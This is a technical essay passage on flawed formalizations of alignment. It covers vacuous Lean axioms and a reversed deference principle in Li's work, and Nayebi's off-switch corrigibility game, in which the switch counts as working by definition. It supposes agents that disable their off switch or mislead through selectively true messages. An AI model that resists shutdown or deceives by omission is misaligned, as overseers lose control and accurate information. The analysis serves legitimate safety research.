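Here `pref p q` means p ≽ q, and `mix p r α` is p with probability α and r otherwise. Because `pref p q` does not require a strict preference, p and q can be the same lottery. If both are a guaranteed car and r is nothing, the axiom requires some gamble between a car and nothing to be strictly better than the guaranteed car. Li proves in a lemma that the independence axiom implies the opposite. So only an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries can satisfy all four axioms, which it can do because the condition `¬ pref r p` never holds for it.

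The theorem is therefore true in Li's version, but it covers only agents that are indifferent between all outcomes. The axiom has the same flaw in Li's English text, so a reviewer who compared the Lean code with the text would have found that they match. One clue to the flaw is that a proof shows a certain mixing weight is always below 1, while the text uses that weight as the utility of an outcome and gives the best outcome a utility of exactly 1.

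Checking the continuity axiom against utility-based preferences, which should satisfy it, would have exposed the error. Li writes that these preferences satisfy "all axioms", but the printed code proves this only for independence. That theorem is correct and useful. The same check for continuity would have failed for any agent that prefers a car to nothing.

Li then defines an aligned AI as one that satisfies `PrefRel`, the structure containing these axioms, and some further conditions. Two of them carry most of the meaning:

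```
deferencePrinciple : ∀ p q,
  (∀ r, humanPrefs p r → humanPrefs q r) → pref p q
safetyConstraint : ∀ p x,
  isCatastrophic x → p.val x > 0 → ∃ q, pref q p
```

These are fields of a Lean structure, so calling an AI aligned in this sense requires proving them. Li does not prove them for any AI system.

Li describes the safety constraint in a comment as "The AI avoids catastrophic outcomes". The code requires only that for every lottery with some risk of catastrophe, there is a lottery at least as good. Every lottery is at least as good as itself, so even an AI whose favourite outcome is the catastrophe satisfies the constraint.

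Replacing `pref` with `strictPref` would not help much. The constraint would then mean that a catastrophe is never the AI's top choice. Suppose an AI gives a perfect day a utility of 1, a catastrophe 0.99 and an ordinary day 0. It satisfies the stricter constraint, but it chooses the catastrophe over an ordinary day whenever no perfect day is available. The author could require the AI to refuse any additional risk of catastrophe, but this conflicts with the textbook continuity axiom. Under that axiom, an agent that prefers a perfect day to an ordinary day, and an ordinary day to a catastrophe, must accept some small risk of catastrophe for a chance of a perfect day. The author has to either decide how much risk is acceptable or give up the axiom.

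The code states the deference principle backwards. According to Li's appendix, the AI should prefer p to q if humans prefer p to everything that they prefer q to, but the code swaps p and q in the inner condition. If humans prefer a holiday to a fine, they also prefer the holiday to everything that they prefer the fine to, so the code requires the AI to consider the fine at least as good as the holiday. This has no effect for now, because `PrefRel` already makes the AI indifferent between everything. But if somebody repaired only the continuity axiom, the code would count an AI with exactly the opposite of human preferences as aligned and one that shared them as misaligned.

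A later part of the paper is about reward models, which learn preferences from human comparisons. Li declares an axiom that if the data are not empty, contain no direct contradiction and fit the model, then the model's preferences are complete and transitive. This axiom is inconsistent. In Li's definition of a reward model, the formula that derives preferences from utilities is only a default value, which Lean allows anyone to override. Let `a` and `b` be two different lotteries:

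```
def badModel : RewardModel Bool where
  utility := fun _ => 0
  pref := fun p q => p = a ∧ q = b
```

This model fits a dataset that contains only the comparison of `a` with `b`. But its preferences are not complete, because it does not rank `b` as at least as good as itself. The axiom implies that they are complete, so Lean can prove anything from the contradiction, including that every AI is safe. With a corrected formula, Li could have proved the claim without an axiom or any conditions on the data, because comparing numbers is always complete and transitive. Theorems that don't use the axiom are unaffected, and `#print axioms` shows which ones do.

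In several places Li's prose claims more than the printed code contains:

| Li's description | Printed Lean code |
|---|---|
| A complete machine-checked proof that a utility function exists | Builds the function and proves some of its properties; an outline in English covers the rest |
| A proof that learned reward models are rational | An axiom |
| Verified bounds on regret, the loss compared with the best policy | No definition of regret |
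| A program that extracts utilities, with 0.85 for Apple stock as sample output | A placeholder that gives every outcome a utility of 0 |

The placeholder happens to be correct, since the only agents that satisfy `PrefRel` are indifferent between all outcomes.

### From corrigibility to an off-switch game

Nayebi (2025) proves the theorems in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* on paper rather than in Lean, but the definitions are exact enough to translate into Lean. The paper starts from five criteria paraphrased from Soares and colleagues. A corrigible agent shuts down when asked, does not stop humans from pressing the shutdown button, does not try to bring about its own shutdown, creates only successors that also respect shutdown, and otherwise pursues its goal.

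The first theorem is about a game with one round. An assistant and a human each observe part of the world. The assistant sends a message and then has three possible moves: it can disable the off switch and act, propose an action and wait, or shut itself off. If it waits, the human replies ON or OFF. The assistant maximizes

α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅,

where the weights α get smaller from left to right. U₁ is 1 for waiting and −1 for either of the other moves. U₂ is a penalty for changing whether the switch works. U₃ is 1 if everything in the assistant's messages is true and −1 otherwise. U₄ is a penalty for side effects, and U₅ is the ordinary reward for the task, between −B and B. The theorem is that if the gaps between the weights are large enough, every optimal assistant waits, preserves the switch, tells the truth, has no side effects and, subject to all that, does its task as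 well as possible.

In plain words, an assistant that gets a large enough reward for waiting will wait. An assistant that switches from another move to waiting gains 2α₁ and loses at most 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅. With B = 1 and weights α₁ to α₅ of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, it gains 14 and loses at most 13.

The proof of this part is sound, but the formal statement replaces "shuts down when asked" with "always waits for a reply". The rules of the game fix what happens after the human replies OFF, and the assistant has no move for ignoring the reply. The human also cannot press the button unless the assistant has asked. The model therefore excludes an agent that keeps working after a press, which is one of the test cases for the shutdown claim.

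The definition of a working switch has a more serious flaw. Nayebi defines the shutdown states as all states that result when the assistant switches itself off or when it waits and the human replies OFF. The switch works in a state if waiting and then receiving OFF leads to a shutdown state. In Lean this could look as follows, where `f` gives the next state:

```
def Shutdown : Set State :=
  {s | ∃ s₀, s = f s₀ .off none ∨ s = f s₀ .wait (some .off)}
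def ButtonFunctional (s : State) : Prop :=
  f s .wait (some .off) ∈ Shutdown

example (s : State) : ButtonFunctional s := ⟨s, Or.inr rfl⟩
```

The last line proves that the switch works in every state, even one in which someone has cut the wire, because whatever happens after OFF counts as a shutdown by definition. U₂ is therefore always 0 and has no effect on the assistant. The assistant still leaves the switch alone in the theorem, but only because the one move that disables it also carries a penalty under U₁. Defining shutdown independently, for instance as a state in which none of the agent's processes are running, would avoid the problem.

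The formal truthfulness condition is also narrower than its name suggests. Because U₃ compares each message with the actual state of the world, a sincere mistake counts as a lie and saying nothing counts as truthful. The assistant may also choose which truths to tell, and in the last step of the proof it picks the permitted message with the best expected task reward, given how the human will respond. If an upgrade saves ten hours of work but deletes the backups, an assistant whose task reward ignores backups might mention only the ten hours. Nayebi notes that a true message can omit crucial information and relies on U₄ to limit the damage. How well U₄ does this depends on which side effects its designer included.

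An earlier result in Nayebi's paper is that no single reward can make an agent corrigible in every environment of a certain kind. That result doesn't rule out the theorem, because it relies on environments in which the agent can tamper with its own reward, and the agent can't do so in the off-switch game. Nayebi instead presents the five separate utilities as the way around the earlier result, but a weighted sum of five utilities is a single reward.

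A further theorem extends the guarantee to many rounds and to agents that have learned the five utilities imperfectly. Reward that arrives one round later counts only γ times as much, for some γ below 1. Let M = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅, the most that the assistant can gain in one round. The theorem assumes that three safety margins are all larger than 2Mγ/(1 − γ). One of these margins is at most α₄. Since α₄ is the smallest of the first four weights, M is more than 4α₄, so the assumption requires

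α₄ > 8α₄ · γ/(1 − γ), and therefore γ < 1/9.

For any larger γ, no choice of weights satisfies the assumptions, so the theorem is vacuous. Researchers who train agents usually choose a γ of 0.9 or more. Nayebi puts the limit as high as 1/3 and suggests clipping the rewards when γ is above that, but the theorem does not include clipping.

The same theorem also guarantees that the net benefit to humans is not negative if the learning error is small enough and g ≥ B, where g is the lowest expected task reward in any round without a safety failure. But no task reward can exceed B, so the assistant would have to earn the maximum in every round. When g = B, the permitted error is 0. The guarantee therefore applies only to a perfect agent, although the abstract claims net benefit for learned agents. A search for contradictory assumptions would not find this problem, because the assumptions are consistent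 in this one extreme case.

Another part bounds the chance of gradually losing control. Nayebi measures loss of control on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is a complete loss. If there has been no safety failure in T rounds, the chance that this measure ever exceeds λ is at most exp(−λ²/(2T)). For 100 rounds and λ = 0.9, the bound is 0.996, barely below the trivial bound of 1.

Somebody who wanted a Lean version would have to settle at least these points:

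| Informal criterion | In Nayebi's model | What a Lean version has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Shuts down when asked | The assistant waits, and the rules of the game do the rest | A move for ignoring OFF, and presses that the assistant did not ask for |
| Does not stop humans from pressing | A switch that works by definition | What has to have stopped in a shutdown state |
| Does not seek its own shutdown | Literally true messages and low side effects | Sincere mistakes, selective truths, and whether a message without side effects always exists |
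| Corrigible successors | New agents inherit the five utilities by definition | A condition that refers to itself, and copies made in other ways |
| Otherwise pursues its goal | The task reward has the lowest weight | Which penalty the weights depend on: the text has "smallest", but the proof needs the mildest one |

The game has a fixed number of rounds, so an author could resolve the self-reference by defining corrigibility first for an agent with no rounds left, then for an agent with one round left, and so on.

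Large gaps between safety rewards and task rewards may still be a good design. Translating the paper into Lean would probably have exposed several of these problems early. For example, anyone who tested the definition with a prover would have immediately found the one-line proof that the switch always works.

### A narrower theorem about debate

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for people to check directly. Two systems argue, and a judge decides which one is right. In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a theorem about "doubly-efficient" debate, and Irving has formalized a version of it in Lean.

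The theorem is about a long computation that needs human judgment at many steps. One debater states the result of each step, the other can dispute a step, and the judge checks the disputed step. Whatever the opponent does, an honest first debater probably wins if the correct answer is yes, and an honest second debater probably wins if it is no. Being honest does not take much more work than running the computation, and the judge needs only a small number of human judgments, however long the computation is. The theorem assumes that small errors in estimating how a human would answer at each step change the final result only slightly.

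Here "honest" means only following a particular strategy, which the paper defines in full, so a reader can understand the theorem without a theory of honesty. As Nayebi points out, the dialogues have a bounded length, so a program can replay and check any of them. The theorem leaves open whether training would produce debaters that follow the honest strategy, and whether a given question can be broken into suitable steps. Its standard of correctness is human judgment, so it does not protect against mistakes in that judgment.

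### Lean proofs in AI papers from 2026

Papers about AI now often come with Lean code, but the code may cover only part of the argument. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) models penalties and human oversight of AI. Its Lean file proves 17 theorems without using any axioms, 8 of them auxiliary lemmas. They concern abstract ordered sets. In the model, a quantity m moves part of the way towards a target D(m) at each step:

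T(m) = m + η(D(m) − m).

The paper argues in prose that this rule meets the conditions of the Lean theorems. It states that the remaining inequalities, which need real analysis, are not in Lean. A reader who heard only that the paper was "machine-checked" might think Lean had verified a claim about oversight.

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) is about coding agents that improve themselves. Its index matches each result with the Lean theorems behind it. According to the index, where a result is statistical, the statistical content appears as an assumption. The index also lists non-vacuity witnesses, which are examples showing that the assumptions can hold, but not that they hold for any real coding agent. These witnesses serve the same purpose as proving that somebody can press the button in the shutdown model.

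*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) separately checks whether its Lean code compiles, which axioms the code uses, and which of the paper's statements it covers. It reports no added axioms and no gaps, but also that a complete formalization of its statements remains open. Like the other two papers, it describes its Lean code without identifying the person or AI system that wrote it.

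*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) is better documented in this respect. It uses an autoformalization workflow to put two theorems into Lean, and an appendix explains how the Lean versions differ from the printed ones. The theorems concern how hard it is to train a model, not whether the model is aligned. They were chosen partly because what was missing could be built on top of the existing Mathlib. If alignment researchers choose theorems in the same way, those that need the fewest new definitions will reach Lean first, and those about deception and manipulation will come last.

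### How alignment differs from mathematics as a target

Mathematicians mostly agree on their definitions. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025), which is about the mathematics of agents that learn from rewards, leaves it to human experts to judge whether a formal statement is right. Experts in that field can compare a definition with several textbooks. No textbook defines "aligned preferences", so a reviewer could not have checked Li's definition this way.

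Yanahama and Sannai suggest that the gap between code that compiles and code with the intended meaning may be wider in specialized fields, because people who know proof assistants well do not know the field's definitions. Alignment also has the opposite problem, because many people who have thought carefully about manipulation have never used a proof assistant. The review protocol uses two experts to address this, but they still need something to agree on.

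Mathematicians can also test a definition against many known results. If somebody defined prime numbers wrongly, hundreds of known theorems would fail. Economists have known for decades that an expected-utility maximizer satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so if a proof of Li's continuity axiom fails for such an agent, the axiom must be wrong. There is no known theorem against which to test a definition of manipulation.

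Alignment researchers can build up a stock of small results for testing formal definitions. Nayebi gives one example, an agent that is corrigible but harmful. The agent always waits for permission, and a careless human always replies ON. Each action is worth −2 and shutting down is worth −1, so the human would be better off replying OFF. A definition of corrigibility that excluded this agent would conflate obedience with benefit. A second agent does good but disables its off switch, and a definition of corrigibility should exclude it. Researchers could check any new definition against examples like these before trying to prove a theorem with it.

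Researchers disagree about what some alignment concepts mean. For corrigibility, Soares and colleagues forbid attempts to manipulate, Carey and Everitt look at effects, and Nayebi requires literally true messages. Three teams could each faithfully formalize a different one of these ideas in Lean, and an agent could satisfy one version and violate another. Mathematicians usually give conflicting definitions different names, as with classical and weak solutions, but all three alignment teams would probably call their result a theorem about corrigibility.

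The last difference is in the names, which are perhaps the most misleading for outsiders. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) defines an alignment property as any set of computable functions. The definition does not mention safety, people or values, so the set of functions that return 7 when the input is 3 is an alignment property, and so is the set of all functions that count as unsafe. The proofs are on paper, and Gumbau Mezquita used Gemini and Claude for structuring and editing.

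The first main result is that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given alignment property, unless all programs have it or none do. This is Rice's theorem, which has been known since 1953. It is true and relevant to safety, but it applies equally to properties unrelated to alignment, such as whether a program returns 7. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that verifiably safe general AI is in conflict with generality itself, not just beyond current engineering. Rice's theorem does not support a conclusion that strong, because it rules out only a single method that works for all programs. Developers can still design a particular program so that they can prove a given property of it, and prove it again after each change.

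Words like "aligned" and "safe" already have a meaning for the public, and a company might quote them without the definitions. Mathematicians also use suggestive names, such as "perfect number", but nobody expects a perfect number to be flawless. Replacing such words with meaningless names helps here, as it does in back-translation. "No algorithm can decide property P for all programs" is still interesting as computer science, but nobody would take it for a discovery about alignment.

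### Narrow properties of software

None of this means that formal statements about AI systems have to be vague or misleading. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, starts from the same mathematics of undecidable problems as Gumbau Mezquita but chooses narrow definitions. An AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper decides which of them may run. A program p can perform a forbidden operation, publish values and return answers. There are three separate rules:

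- **Safety:** when run on input 0, p never performs the forbidden operation.
- **Confidentiality:** p publishes the same sequence of values whichever of two secrets it receives.
- **Response:** for every input, p eventually returns a valid answer.

Pérez-Acle also explains what the rules leave out, so readers can see the theorem's limits. The confidentiality rule does not cover timing, so a program may reveal the secret by running more slowly for one value than for the other. The response rule sets no deadline and no standard for the quality of the answer.

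For safety, a gatekeeper can eventually confirm every violation by running the program, but no checkable set of rules can approve all the safe programs and no others. For example, a program might search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and perform the forbidden operation if it finds one. That program is safe exactly if the conjecture is true. For confidentiality and response, no procedure can confirm every violation either. Pérez-Acle adds that the theorems describe the worst case and do not show that deployed agents fail.

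Engineers have proved properties like these for real software. The best-known case is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can access. In 2009 its developers finished proving in Isabelle that about 8,700 lines of C code behave as a formal specification requires. They also listed their assumptions, including that the hardware works correctly. Such specifications are hard to write, but they refer to things like memory addresses and permissions, which engineers already describe precisely, so people do not disagree about whether a program has read memory that it should not.

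Even so, verified software can contain errors that its proofs don't catch. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, which have to keep data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. Most were where the verified code relied on unverified code, for example to use the network or store files, and a few were in the specifications or the verification tools. In terms of the four conditions for a safety proof, the proofs were valid, but some definitions and assumptions about the surrounding system were wrong.

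One part of the shutdown claim resembles this kind of software property: after an authorized press, the agent and every program it has started stop within ten seconds. A team could try to prove this about the operating system that runs the agent, using terms such as processes, permissions and clocks. The team would not need to formalize the neural network, as long as the agent can start programs only through that operating system. A proof about the operating system would not be enough for the requirement not to deceive the operator, because that requirement depends on what the agent says and what the operator comes to believe.
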